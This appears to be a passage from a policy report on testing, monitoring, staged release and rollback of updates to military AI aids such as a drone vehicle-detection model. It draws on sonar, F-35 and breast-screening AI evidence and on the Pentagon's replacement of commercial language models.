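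DOT&E reported that for fiscal 2009 the Navy planned to add new functions more slowly so that testing could come before fielding. But even with two years between builds, the Navy did not finish testing APB-09 until early fiscal 2012, too late for the results to influence APB-11, according to DOT&E.

Later builds had even longer delays. The Navy began installing APB-17 in August 2019 and APB-19 in November 2020, but did not start testing them with operators in the laboratory until January 2022. Connection problems between two laboratory sites then delayed the test. DOT&E's *Acoustic Rapid Commercial-off-the-Shelf Insertion (A-RCI)* said there was not enough data for even a preliminary assessment of either build, although crews had by then been using APB-17 for more than two years.

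A short test therefore protects operators only if the release waits for it. The drone program can arrange this more easily than the Navy could, because its test needs a room, some stored footage and four analysts. The program should reserve the analysts before the model is ready and treat the test as part of the release.

### Borrowing from an earlier trial

Bayesian statistics offers another way to get more out of a small test. Testers combine the new results with those of the earlier trial, but give the old results less weight because the model has changed. DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) supports combining data from several test events in general. In a simple version of the method, the testers choose a weight *w* between 0 and 1 and calculate:

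combined rate = (new successes + *w* × old successes) ÷ (new cases + *w* × old cases)

Suppose analysts in the full trial reported 168 of 200 vehicles, or 84%. In a short test of the updated model, they report 42 of 50, also 84%. With a weight of 0.25, the old trial counts as 50 vehicles, of which the analysts reported 42. The combined result is 84 out of 100.

The program requires the lower end of the 95% interval to be at least 75%. The table shows approximate intervals for this harmless update and for a harmful one. With the harmful update, the analysts report only 35 of 50 vehicles.

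| Weight of the old trial | Harmless update, 42 of 50 | Harmful update, 35 of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 74–94%, fail | 57–83%, fail |
| 0.25 | 77–91%, pass | 69–85%, fail |
| 1 | 80–88%, pass | 76–86%, pass |

Without the old data, the test is too small to pass even the harmless update. If the old data are given a weight of 0.25, the test passes the harmless update and rejects the harmful one. At full weight, the 200 old vehicles outweigh the 50 new ones, and the harmful update passes because the analysts did well with a different model.

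The example makes a weight of 0.25 look better than it is, because no formula can supply the right weight. The weight expresses how similar the testers believe the two teams are, which is what the test is supposed to determine. Methods that automatically lower the weight when old and new results conflict may do so too late, because with only 50 new vehicles, even a drop from 84% to 70% is barely distinguishable from chance.

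Testers should therefore use the comparison of the two models to set the old trial's weight before they see any results. The weight should be zero if the aid has taken over a decision from the analyst or has a new kind of output, because the old trial then measured a different job. For other updates, testers should report the result at several weights. If the update passes only when the old trial counts in full, the new test has contributed very little.

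Testers can also borrow only part of the old data. The old trial is good evidence for shapes on which the models agree, but poor evidence for the rest. In the 1,000-case example, the team got 920 of the 930 agreed cases right with the old model, and the testers can count that result at full weight. For the other 70 cases, they use only new data, in which the team gets 40 right. The total is 960 out of 1,000, which is the team's true score just after the update. A test limited to disagreements implicitly relies on the same calculation, so a drop on the ordinary shapes is an important warning.

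### A standing panel of analysts

A standing panel makes it easier to find four analysts every few months. The Navy's sonar program set up a group with a related purpose, according to the Naval Submarine League. Its members were mainly senior sonar chiefs from readiness evaluation teams, naval intelligence and a submarine development squadron, and they worked on how operators use the system.

Such experts are good at spotting what a test should cover, but a panel of experts alone would not represent ordinary users. The sonar test showed that proficiency can affect results as much as a new build does. The drone program could recruit 12 analysts with different levels of experience and use four of them in each quarterly test. Each analyst would take part about once every nine months and use the aid in regular work between tests.

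The drone program should also expect some analysts to be absent. F-35 testers have to plan and fund 12 test aircraft to have eight available for most missions. At the same ratio, the program should book six analysts if it needs four.

Reusing the same analysts can hide the harm an update does, because they get better at the test with practice. If practice adds two points to their score between tests and the update takes two away, the score doesn't change and the update looks harmless. If the analysts use both the old and updated models in the same session, practice should raise both scores, and the updated model's score should still be two points lower.

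Even with that comparison, the test can underestimate the loss if panel members learn that the tests contain many new errors and start checking boxes that their colleagues would accept. The extra checking helps them more with the new model than with the old one, whose errors they already know. The program can include one or two first-time participants in every test and compare them with the regulars. If the newcomers' performance drops much more than the regulars' after an update, the program should replace part of the panel.

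### Tests inside exercises

Military exercises bring together crews, aircraft and a mock enemy that a test program could rarely afford on its own. F-35 testers fly some of their trials in large joint exercises because the scenarios are more realistic than those in their own small, tightly controlled tests. The sonar program collected two days of data on APB-19 during an exercise with an allied diesel submarine.

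But testers don't control the timetable of an exercise. In 2017 the Navy scheduled the same two-day sonar test three times and cancelled it every time because of weather, maintenance or a more important job for the submarine. The next year, a test of APB-15 during the Rim of the Pacific exercise did not happen because the target submarine became unavailable.

An exercise also happens only once, so the analyst can't watch the same convoy with the old model and then with the new one. The drone program can get around this by recording the video and fitting the vehicles with location trackers. It can then replay realistic footage, with known answers, to other analysts using any version of the model. Even if an exercise takes place too early to test the next update, its footage will be useful for testing several later ones.

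### Grouping the updates

Not every update has to reach analysts as soon as it is ready. A program can let low-risk changes through as they come and save up those that analysts will notice. For a unit where a serious fault would have a moderate impact, the schedule might look like this:

| How often | What changes for the analysts | Test with people |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly | Retraining that passes the regression gate and stays within all the limits | None |
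| Quarterly | New alert thresholds, displays and vehicle types, released together | Short team test with four panel members |
| Yearly | Nothing new for the trial itself | Full trial of the current version with eight analysts |

At the earlier figure of 192 hours for a full trial, this schedule takes 288 hours of analyst time a year. A unit whose members' lives depend on the reports needs a short test before every release, so it should probably skip the monthly ones.

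Grouping updates means analysts have to learn new habits four times a year instead of twelve, and trainers can prepare one proper session for each release. Testers also test the changes together, as analysts will use them. But a bad result is harder to explain. If the threshold, display and model have all changed, testers may have to run extra sessions to find the cause.

Full trials should follow a set schedule and defined triggers, not someone's feeling that one is due. For the sonar system, DOT&E recommended a test against a modern diesel-electric submarine at least every second build, and whenever new sensors or software improved the system's ability to hunt submarines. The drone program could do the same, with a fixed yearly trial and an earlier one if a trigger requires it.

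Test plans can also follow the release schedule. According to DOT&E, the F-22 fighter program is writing one overall test plan for releases over several years, with a shorter annex for each yearly release. A drone program with quarterly releases could write one plan a year and add a page for each release.

### The F-35's six-month plan

In 2018 the F-35 program planned to release small batches of software every six months. Defense News' *F-35 program not moving quick enough to get software out on time* (2021) explained that each release was to consist of four increments. The contractor, Lockheed Martin, would write the code, test it, fix the faults and test again before the software reached operational aircraft. Recent releases had needed more increments because faults kept appearing. GAO found in 2021 that the program had set no targets for software quality.

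In October 2021 the F-35 program doubled the interval to 12 months to allow more time for testing, feedback and corrections, according to GAO's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter*. Later figures in DOT&E's *F-35 Lightning II* suggest that the extra time was not enough.

| Release | Software versions planned | Versions needed | Planned fielding | Actual fielding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30R06 | 4 | 7 | April 2021 | September 2021 |
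| 30R07 | 3 | 8 | May 2022 | May 2022, without all planned functions |
| 30R08 | 3 | At least 13 | March 2023 | Not fielded by the end of September 2025 |

In February 2024 the operational testers stopped testing 30R08 because of critical faults and unstable software. They resumed limited testing in October. During fiscal 2025 they filed 17 deficiency reports on 30R08, six in the most severe category. Many concerned functions that had worked in earlier versions, which DOT&E took as a sign of inadequate integration and regression testing. For most of the year, the testers flew unfinished versions to help the developers find faults. The dedicated operational test began only in September 2025, and the fleet received no new combat capability that year.

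This wasted scarce crews. The drone program should send a model to its panel only after the model has passed the regression gate. Otherwise, the analysts will spend their day finding faults that a computer could have found overnight.

To make the software stable on the F-35's upgraded computers, the program also disabled some combat functions that older aircraft had. DOT&E reported that the armed services refused to accept the upgraded aircraft until July 2024. So the drone program should treat a move to a new computer as an update, even if the AI model is supposed to stay the same.

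A missed release can also make the next one harder for operators. Defense Daily quoted an official who said that the functions of one unfielded release had been added to the next, and that pilots would get "a huge jump in capability". They would also have to learn two releases' worth of changes at once.

According to GAO's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter* (2025), the Pentagon's F-35 program planned to cut the number of functions in Block 4, its main modernization effort, because officials wanted a more predictable pace. It planned to finish the smaller package in 2031 at the earliest, five years later than the original date for the full package.

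Outsiders can't easily tell whether the new plan is working. The Pentagon blocked the public release of GAO's June 2026 assessment, according to the South China Morning Post's *Pentagon blocks review of F-35 project for first time in over 20 years* (2026). *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, 2026) reported in August that DOT&E had removed all its public reports from its website. The watchdog group POGO has posted links to the annual reports, so the older evidence on the F-35 and the sonar system is still available.

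The sonar program kept issuing builds while its tests fell behind. The F-35's testers refused to continue with faulty software, and the release was delayed by years. A drone program can avoid both outcomes by keeping release dates fixed and letting the contents vary. If the new display isn't ready or fails its test, the quarterly release goes out without it, after a check that the remaining changes still work together. The 30R07 release came out on time roughly this way. But if delayed items keep piling up, as they did on the F-35, the program is trying to change too much.

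### When the enemy changes tactics

A longer interval between releases can reduce the team's performance if an enemy adapts. Suppose the enemy adopts a new camouflage net, and the share of vehicles that the drone model marks falls from 90% to 60%. If the analyst still accepts 90% of correct marks and finds 30% of the unmarked vehicles, the team now reports 66% of vehicles instead of 84%.

Engineers retrain the model on footage of the nets, and the fix could be ready at any point in the release cycle. On average it then waits for half the interval between releases. If 1,000 vehicles pass under the drones in six months, the wait has the following effect:

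| Time between releases | Average wait for a finished fix | Extra vehicles that go unreported |
|---|---|---|
| One month | Two weeks | 15 |
| Three months | Six or seven weeks | 45 |
| One year | Six months | 180 |

Releasing quarterly instead of monthly means losing 30 more vehicles each time the enemy makes a change this large. An enemy who knew the schedule could do more damage by introducing the nets just after a release. This is a strong reason to keep a route for urgent releases outside the normal schedule.

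It also supports using that route before a proper test with analysts. If the fix restores the model to 90%, the pair does better with the fix than without it as long as the analyst accepts more than 70% of correct marks. Waiting would be the better choice only if her acceptance rate fell by more than 20 percentage points.

But that is true only where the enemy uses the nets. Elsewhere, the pair still reports 84% with the old model, so the fix brings no benefit and any drop in the analyst's acceptance rate is a loss. The urgent version should therefore go only to units that face the new threat, even if other commanders ask for it. Other units can wait for the next quarterly release.

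The fix should contain no other changes, even though developers may want to add improvements that have been waiting for months. A narrow change produces a short list of cases where the old and new versions disagree, so someone can look at every one before the release. The model still has to go through the regression gate overnight. The next morning, two analysts can spend two hours on the disagreements. Two people can't provide a reliable score, but they would probably notice if the model had begun to mark haystacks as covered tanks.

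The panel should then run the normal short team test within about two weeks, while the urgent version's approval is still temporary. If the version fails, the program has to compare it with those units' actual alternative, a model that misses 40% of the vehicles. The program may keep the failed version in use with those units, with a warning about its new errors, until engineers produce a better one.

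Urgent software can still get an independent assessment. In February 2024, DOT&E issued an early fielding report on an urgent software build for the Mk 48 torpedo in shallow water. The greater risk is that the urgent route becomes the usual one, because it is faster and requires less testing. The program should track how often it uses this route. If it uses it more than two or three times a year, either managers are calling ordinary updates urgent, or the enemy is changing faster than the schedule allows and releases should be more frequent.

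## Field monitoring, staged release and rollback

Field monitoring can reveal a large fault in an updated model within days. But with a new release every month, it can rarely show that an uncommon but serious error has stayed uncommon. The program therefore needs to limit how many analysts depend on a new version while evidence builds up, and to have a tested procedure for restoring the old one.

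### What to log

The Pentagon's AI testing manual calls for a monitoring plan and timely detection of "data drift", a change over time in the data that a model receives. It doesn't list the measurements to take. The table gives a reasonable minimum for the drone aid.

| What the program logs | What a change may mean | What stays uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs, such as terrain, weather and camera settings | The footage no longer resembles the test footage | Whether the model copes with it |
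| Model outputs, such as boxes per hour, vehicle types and scores | The model has started to confuse two types, or its threshold is wrong | Whether there are simply more vehicles |
| Share of boxes that analysts accept or override | Analysts agree with the model more or less often | Who is right |
| Time per decision | Analysts are overloaded or checking less carefully | Whether they have just become more skilled |
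| Vehicles that analysts add by hand | The model is missing a type of vehicle | How many vehicles both of them miss |
| Later corrections to reports | Errors are getting past both model and analyst | How many errors nobody discovers |

Each record should include the versions of the model and the camera's software. Without them, engineers can't tell whether a change in the figures began with an update.

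A unit in the field may not be able to send all this back. The National Academies committee warned that many commercial monitoring tools are designed for a constant, fast connection, which many forward units lack. Some self-driving car systems reduce the amount of data by saving it when the AI and the driver disagree. If the drone program saved only disagreements, it would keep the boxes that analysts rejected but lose every wrong box they accepted. The program should also save a small random sample of accepted boxes and of video without any boxes.

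### Three teams with the same acceptance rate

The acceptance rate is the easiest of these measures to collect and the easiest to misread. Suppose a share *q* of the model's boxes are right. The analyst accepts a share *a* of the right boxes and a share *e* of the wrong ones. Then:

acceptance rate = *q* × *a* + (1 − *q*) × *e*

The log contains only the result, and very different teams can produce the same result. The table shows three such teams, each with 100 boxes.

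| Team | Right boxes accepted | Wrong boxes accepted | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good model, careful analyst | 90 of 90 | 0 of 10 | 90% |
| Worse model, analyst who misses half of its errors | 80 of 80 | 10 of 20 | 90% |
| Good model, analyst who rejects one box in ten without looking | 81 of 90 | 9 of 10 | 90% |

The careful analyst accepts no wrong boxes. For the other two, at least one accepted box in ten is wrong. If the model slowly got worse while the analyst slowly stopped checking, the program could move from the top row to the middle one with no change in the acceptance rate.

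Hospitals have the same problem. Poursoltan, Boussina and colleagues (2026) point out in *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* that when doctors rarely edit an AI's drafts, the drafts may be accurate or the doctors may not be reading them closely. Overrides are also ambiguous, because the person overriding the AI may be the one who is wrong. In a study they cite, AI models and hospital staff extracted the same data from patient records, and nearly half of the discrepancies were the staff's mistakes.

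Decision times help only a little. If an analyst's typical time per box falls from twelve seconds to four, she may have stopped looking or learned what to look for. The program needs data on which boxes were right to separate *a* from *e*.

### When nobody learns the truth

The truth about a target often emerges late, for an unrepresentative sample of cases, or not at all. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that Project Maven's AI detected a vehicle that human observers had missed during the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria. The ground commander called in an attack, which killed two men and blew off the right arm of a third, Barakat. Barakat said they were farm labourers driving home from work. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review. The AI's part in the attack became public only in 2026.

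If the model were scored on finding vehicles, this detection would be logged as a success, because there was a vehicle. Measuring the model's accuracy could not settle the dispute, which is about who was in the vehicle.

Investigations seldom supply the missing information. The Center for Civilians in Conflict's *In Search of Answers* examined 228 US military investigations of possible civilian casualties in Afghanistan, Iraq and Syria between 2002 and 2015. It found that the military had failed to investigate some incidents that warranted it. The Intercept (2020) reported that investigators had inspected the site in only 16% of the cases. According to the Department of Defense Inspector General (2026), the Pentagon was building a data platform with standard reports of civilian harm, but the Army stopped funding it and the platform was not delivered in October 2025 as planned.

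Even accurate feedback can mislead if it comes from the easy cases. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 vehicles in the analysts' reports are errors, a rate of 5%. Patrols can visit only the 200 near main roads, where the view from the air is clear and four are errors. The feedback therefore shows an error rate of 2%. It also leaves out the boxes that analysts wrongly rejected, because patrols are sent only to vehicles in the reports.

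Successful warnings can also look like errors. Poursoltan and colleagues describe how, when a hospital alert prompts staff to prevent a patient's decline, the prediction looks wrong. Likewise, if the drone aid warns of an ambush and the convoy takes another road, there is no attack to confirm the warning.

### How many checks it takes

When the correct answers aren't known, expert review is the usual substitute. Suppose specialists check a random sample of 200 uses a week, where a use is one box that an analyst has accepted or rejected. How long would they need to show that harmful errors are rare?

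If the true rate of harmful errors is *p*, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent checks is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With 3,000 checks and a rate of 1 in 1,000, that chance is just under 5%. So if the specialists find no harmful errors in 3,000 uses, they can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1 in 1,000. At 200 checks a week, this takes 15 weeks. With monthly releases, three newer versions will have come out by then.

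One harmful error among those checks raises the requirement to about 4,740 uses, or 24 weeks. If the specialists fail to recognise a third of the errors they see, 3,000 clean checks support only the claim that the error rate is below about 1 in 670.

Detecting a deterioration is easier if the change is large. Suppose the normal error rate is 1% and the program wants to notice a rise to 2%. It accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of catching a real rise. The standard formula for the number of checks is:

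*n* = [1.645 × √(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)) + 0.84 × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁))]² ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₀)²

With *p*₀ = 0.01 and *p*₁ = 0.02, the formula, which is approximate, gives about 800 checks, or four weeks. The program might raise the alarm at 13 errors in 800 checks, which would give a false alarm about 6% of the time and catch the rise about 81% of the time.

| What the program wants to find out | Checked uses | Weeks at 200 a week | Newer monthly releases by then |
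|---|---|---|---|
| Has the error rate risen from 1% to 5%? | About 80 | Less than 1 | 0 |
| Has it risen from 1% to 2%? | About 800 | 4 | 0, but the next is days away |
| Is the rate of harmful errors below 1 in 1,000? | 3,000 with none found | 15 | 3 |
| Has the rate of harmful errors risen from 0.1% to 0.2%? | About 8,000 | 40 | 9 |

Monitoring can therefore catch a doubling of common errors just before the next version replaces the faulty one, but it can't show that any single monthly version is safe from rare errors. Pooling the checks from several versions would measure their average, so three good versions could mask a bad one.

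The checks also take time. At three minutes each, 200 checks take ten hours a week, or 520 hours a year. The full trial described earlier took 192 hours of analyst time.

### A software upgrade on the X-ray machines

Some faults are large enough to detect without knowing the correct answers. One well-measured example comes from a breast-screening service in Scotland, where the AI itself never changed. Researchers ran a commercial AI on stored images from 55,916 examinations that the service had carried out between April 2016 and March 2019, and the results did not affect anyone's care.

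With its standard threshold, the AI would have recalled 47.7% of the women for further tests, compared with 5.0% for the service itself. The supplier then used a sample of the service's images to set a new threshold. This lowered the recall rate but revealed that on four of the five X-ray machines, all of the same make and model, the AI's recall rate had jumped on a particular date, which differed between machines.

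The researchers found from the technical data stored with the images that each jump coincided with a software upgrade on the machine. The AI would have recalled 8% to 13% of women in a given month with the old software and 24% to 39% with the new software. The service's first human reader recalled 4% to 7% a month before the upgrade and 3% to 8% after it, so people looking at the same images had little reason to suspect a problem.

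Using separate thresholds for the two software versions lowered the AI's overall recall rate to 13.0%. In the examinations the supplier had not used to set the thresholds, the AI would still have flagged 277 of the 303 cancers found at screening.

For the drone aid, the equivalent would be new camera software that sharpens the picture. This would not trigger the program's update procedure, because the model itself has not changed. A chart of boxes per hour for each aircraft would show the change within a day or two. A fleet-wide average might show only a slow rise as aircraft got the new software one by one, which would look more like a change in the enemy's behaviour. Any change to the camera, the video link or the display should therefore go into the same log as model updates.

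### Silent running

A program can look for such faults before analysts depend on a new version. In silent running, the new model processes live data alongside the old one, but decision-makers do not see its output.

Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, tested Google's screening AI on 9,266 cases at 12 sites in London. After about two weeks, the AI was flagging 11.3% of women at one screening service and 12.3% at the other, while the first human readers recalled 3.8% and 5.3%. The researchers had set the AI's threshold with images from around 2016, and the imaging machines and readers had changed since then. After they adjusted the threshold, the AI's rates fell to 6.7% and 10.0%. The higher rate still missed their target of staying within two percentage points of the human reader.

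They used the recall rate because nobody yet knew which women had cancer. The part of the study that used old mammograms had 39 months of follow-up. Even the recall rate varied so much from week to week that a gradual drift would have been hard to see. Two months of data was also too little to check whether the AI worked equally well for different groups of women.

Silent running can also catch a complete failure. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes an AI that predicts from ultrasound images which infants with a swollen kidney will need surgery. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, it scored 0.90 in development and 0.50 in the silent trial, where it flagged every kidney. The main reason was that the original images were JPEG files and the new ones were PNG files. When the researchers converted the new images to JPEGs, the score rose to 0.85. A new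 video link that compresses footage differently could make the drone aid fail in the same way.

If the drone program ran the new model silently for a week, it would learn the model's alert rate on current footage and get a list of every box on which the two versions differ. Experts should then judge which version was right in each case, without knowing which version produced which box. The analysts' logged decisions are a poor guide because the analysts saw only the old model's boxes. If an analyst accepted a wrong box, the new model's correct answer would count as an error.

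Reviewing the cases where an AI and its human users disagree doesn't reveal the mistakes they share. In *A Prospective Analysis of Screen Detected Cancers* (Smith, Walker-Stabeler and colleagues, 2024), a breast-screening AI ran silently for eight months alongside the usual two human readers. The team reviewed the cases where the AI and the readers disagreed and those that both flagged for recall. The review left out the women whom both had cleared, and therefore any cancers that both had missed.

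Silent running also can't show how an analyst will respond to the new boxes, because she never sees them. It can show that the new model marks wrecks as working tanks, but not whether she will catch the error. It also takes time, and in the earlier example of new camouflage nets, each week of delay means about seven more unreported vehicles. A small aircraft may not have enough computing power to run two models at once, so the program may have to run the new one on recorded video after the aircraft lands.

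### Releasing to a few units first

In a staged release, a few units get the update while the others keep the old version and serve as a comparison group. The review *Agentic AI workflows in anatomic pathology* recommends a similar order for laboratories, with silent running first, then a limited pilot with human approval and a tested fallback, and only then full use.

The comparison group accounts for changes other than the update. Suppose that during a month of dust storms, the error rate rises from 1.0% to 2.2% in the updated units and from 1.0% to 1.8% in the units with the old version. The storms probably explain most of the increase in the updated units, and the update accounts for about 0.4 percentage points.

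The program should choose the first units by lot. Volunteers are easier to find but may be keener or better trained than the rest. In a German study of 463,094 women, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.7 without it. The radiologists chose when to use the AI, so their choices may explain some of the difference.

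Small programs can't learn much about modest changes from a staged release. If the error rate in both groups is uncertain, detecting a difference between 1% and 2% takes about 1,830 checks in each group, or 18 weeks at 200 checks a week in total. In a two-week first stage with 200 checks a week in each group, the program would have a good chance of noticing an increase only if the rate rose to about 4%. Differences between units make the update's effect even harder to detect. If two of six units get the update, those two would have the worst results by chance one time in 15.

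A staged release is better at limiting harm than at measuring it. Suppose 30 analysts each handle 40 boxes an hour for 160 hours a month, or 192,000 boxes in total. If an update raises the error rate from 1% to 2% and the change takes a month to detect, the analysts make about 1,900 extra errors in that month. If only ten analysts have the update, those ten make about 640 extra errors.

A later stage can provide more evidence if units receive the update on different dates, because the program can then compare each unit with its own earlier results and with units still waiting for it. The staggered upgrades on the Scottish X-ray machines made the cause easy to find for the same reason, although nobody had planned it.

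Staging also means that two versions are in use at the same time. If the first stage lasts two weeks, they overlap about half the time with monthly releases and two weeks in every thirteen with quarterly releases.

### Planted cases and expert review

To find out whether analysts are still checking, a program can plant clips with known answers in their normal work. Some should contain correct boxes and some wrong ones. The share of wrong boxes that analysts accept is *e*, which the acceptance rate alone does not show.

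Planting errors takes far fewer cases than waiting for natural ones. If analysts normally accept 10% of planted errors, the program needs about 70 planted errors to detect a rise to 20%. At five per analyst a week, 30 analysts would see 70 in about three days. A single analyst would take 14 weeks, so the method is better for evaluating a software version than an individual analyst.

The best source of material for planted clips is the list of new errors from the regression tests or silent running. If the analyst learns the right answer straight after each clip, she also gets some practice with the new model's mistakes. But planted clips can test her only on errors that somebody already knows about. If they look different from the live video, she will spot them and be careful only then. The software must remove planted vehicles before a report leaves the unit, and a commander should be able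 to switch the clips off during an operation.

Periodic expert review can catch errors that nobody thought to plant, including a new kind of mistake that both the model and the analysts have been making for weeks. The experts should see a random sample of accepted boxes, rejected boxes and video with no boxes, without seeing what the analyst decided. They are still limited to what the video shows. A good decoy may fool them too, and they can't tell who is inside a vehicle any better than the analyst can.

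It is unclear whether organisations do this work reliably. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a 2026 review, found little direct evidence of how health organisations monitor, adapt and retire AI models in routine practice. A military program that offers monitoring in place of a trial should be able to show recent monitoring results as well as a plan.

### When to go back

A rollback needs triggers, just as a new trial does, and someone on duty with the authority to act on them. For the drone aid, the program might return to the old version if any of these happens:

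- the alert rate in one type of terrain moves by more than 50% and nothing on the ground explains it
- experts confirm two high-consequence errors of the same kind within a week
- analysts accept at least twice the usual share of planted errors

Not every alarm should lead to a rollback. A program that tests five measures every week, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, can expect 13 false alarms a year even if nothing is wrong. A sensible first response is to stop sending the update to more units and have someone look at the clips that day. If the suspected error could get people killed, the program should roll back before investigating.

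Sometimes a rollback won't help. In Scotland, an older version of the AI might have performed just as badly with the new X-ray software. Program staff have to find out whether the fault lies in the model, the camera or the link between them, and they should test the old model on current footage before returning anyone to it.

Updates are harder to withdraw from units without a connection. OpenAI needed about 24 hours to withdraw its faulty update to GPT-4o, which ran on the company's own servers. A drone unit may be out of contact for ten days. Each unit should therefore keep the previous version on its own computers, so that a short radio message is enough to order the switch. If headquarters hasn't renewed a new version by its expiry date, reminding the local commander is safer than reverting automatically, because the aid might otherwise switch in the middle of a battle to a model that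 can't detect the enemy's new nets.

Because some units will be cut off, several versions will be in use for a while. This also happens in civil systems. *Subcategorisation of Data for AI Models in Healthcare* found at least nine software versions among one manufacturer's mammograms in a single collection. If half of the drone units have an error rate of 1% and the other half 3%, the overall rate of 2% matches none of them. Reports should also name the software version, so that headquarters can find and recheck any report produced with a faulty version.

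The analysts also have to readjust, and how much this hurts their performance depends on how long they have used the new version. The table shows this for the 1,000-case example.

| When the program rolls back | Team score with the new version | Team score just after the rollback |
|---|---|---|
| Before the analyst changes her habits | 96.0% | 98.0% |
| After she has fully learned the new model | 98.6% | 93.6% |

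In the late rollback, she no longer checks the 50 cases that the update had fixed, and the old model gets all of them wrong. The drop is probably smaller in practice, because she has used the old model before and may remember its faults. But a rollback can do more harm than the error it removes. After a month or so, it may be better to keep the new model, warn analysts about the specific error and send out a narrow fix. If the program goes back to the old model, it should remind analysts of that model's errors and give them some practice clips.

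### Finding harm after it happens

The main ethical objection to field monitoring is that it finds harm only after somebody has suffered it. A team trial uses staged footage, so a wrong box hurts nobody. Monitoring relies on real errors, and the people under the drones never agreed to be part of the experiment. If one of those errors leads to a deadly strike, rolling back the update the next day cannot undo the deaths.

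Defenders of monitoring can reply that trials miss rare failures. If a harmful error occurs once in 1,000 vehicles, a trial with 200 vehicles has an 82% chance of missing it. No affordable trial would reduce that chance by much, so some failures will first appear in the field, and it is better to look for them there than not to.

The reply is right about rare failures, but that doesn't justify skipping a test for common ones. If the error occurs once in 100 vehicles, there is an 87% chance that it will appear at least once in the same trial, before anyone gets hurt. A program that released the update untested and relied on monitoring would expose people in the field to errors that a few days' work with analysts could probably have revealed.

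An update should go first to units whose reports another team checks before anyone acts on them, because errors there are most likely to be corrected. Where a report can lead directly to a strike, silent running and a short team test should come before the first release, however small that release is.

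## Replacing a commercial language model on short notice

Unlike the drone aid's model, which has one job, a commercial language model may do thousands, and its vendor decides when it changes. In 2026 the Pentagon also had to replace such a model within months, after a dispute with Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Officials have said which of the new models users like and which are fast, but have given no figures on how well people work with them.

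### Thousands of jobs and no single score

The drone model labels shapes, so engineers can count how many it gets right. A summary of an intelligence report has no single right version, and the same model may word it differently each time. To compare two models, testers have to break the task into parts they can score. For example, they can list the important facts in each report beforehand and check whether the summary states them correctly.

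Suppose analysts list 1,000 key facts from 200 old reports. The old model's summaries include 920 of them. The new model's include 940 but omit 30 that the old model's included, so backward compatibility is 890 ÷ 920, or 96.7%. If 15 of those 30 facts are warnings that a claim is unconfirmed, analysts may start to mistake rumours for facts, even though the new model includes more key facts overall. The new summaries may also take longer to read. If their average length grows from 150 words to 225, an analyst who reads 40 in a shift at 200 words a minute needs 45 minutes instead of 30.

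A model's score on one task is also a poor guide to its performance on another. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) cites a 2025 benchmark in which leading models gave false answers to roughly 27% to 85% of short factual questions. When the questions were about things that don't exist, models invented answers up to 94% of the time. Current models may do much better, but a program still has to measure how well a model performs the program's own task.

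The change is also harder to describe, because a vendor can retrain the model, rewrite its standing instructions or tighten a filter without telling the customer. OpenAI, for example, did not announce the GPT-4o update that it later withdrew. The Pentagon's AI test manual excludes generative models, so it doesn't help.

Users adapt their prompts, the instructions they type, to the model they have. By April 2026, people had built more than 100,000 agents on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's internal AI service, according to Nextgov's *Pentagon adds Google's latest model to GenAI.mil as usage soars* (2026). These agents use a language model to carry out tasks without a person directing each step. Checking each agent for one minute after a change of model would take almost 1,700 hours. A program therefore has to rate the risk of each important use separately. One rating for the whole model would be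 far too strict for travel forms or far too lax for targeting.

### How long new models took to reach GenAI.mil

When the War Department launched GenAI.mil in December 2025, it described Google's Gemini as the first of several models. The 30-day goal came a month later, but the models added in 2026 took much longer than 30 days.

| Model | Start of the count | Available on GenAI.mil | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
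| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Public preview, February 19, 2026 | April 27, 2026 | 67 |
| ChatGPT | OpenAI's announcement, February 9, 2026 | August 31, 2026 | 203 |
| Grok | First report of its addition, December 22, 2025 | August 31, 2026 | 252 |

The Gemini count is the only one that, like the 30-day goal, starts from a public release. The University of Florida's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* gives the preview date, and *New Google Gemini Models Added to Pentagon AI Portal, US Says* (Salcedo, 2026) reported the Pentagon's announcement on April 27. Google put the interval at eight weeks. By either count, the upgrade took about twice as long as the goal allows, even though Google was already on the platform.

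The other two counts show how long it can take to bring in a new vendor. OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) announced the plan in February. In June the company expected a debut in early July, according to *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in ‘early July’, OpenAI says* (Konkel and Kelley, 2026), but that date passed without a launch. The start date for xAI's Grok is less certain. Breaking Defense's *ChatGPT will be available to 3 million military users on GenAI.mil* (2026) described Grok as added just before Christmas, but officials said it came online with ChatGPT at the end of August, according to *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026).

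Security apparently took up much of the time. Nextgov's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026) reported "months of security testing" before ChatGPT's release. A former official said in Military Times' *The military's ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon's GenAI platform* (2026) that this kind of testing involves the Pentagon's network agency and the National Security Agency. Karen Dahut, who runs Google's public-sector business, said Google gets its software accredited faster because it serves the government from its commercial cloud instead of separate data centres.

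None of these accounts mentions a test that scored people's work with the new model, though there was time for one. Defence users had Gemini 3.1 Pro in preview for several weeks before its general release. A month of testing with users, even if it had started after the security review, would have added about 15% to ChatGPT's 203 days.

### Claude's removal from classified systems

According to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, in late 2024 Anthropic became the first AI company to meet the Pentagon's requirements for classified networks. Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026) reported that Claude was still the only model on those networks in February 2026. The military used it in the Maven Smart System, a platform from the software company Palantir for intelligence analysis and targeting.

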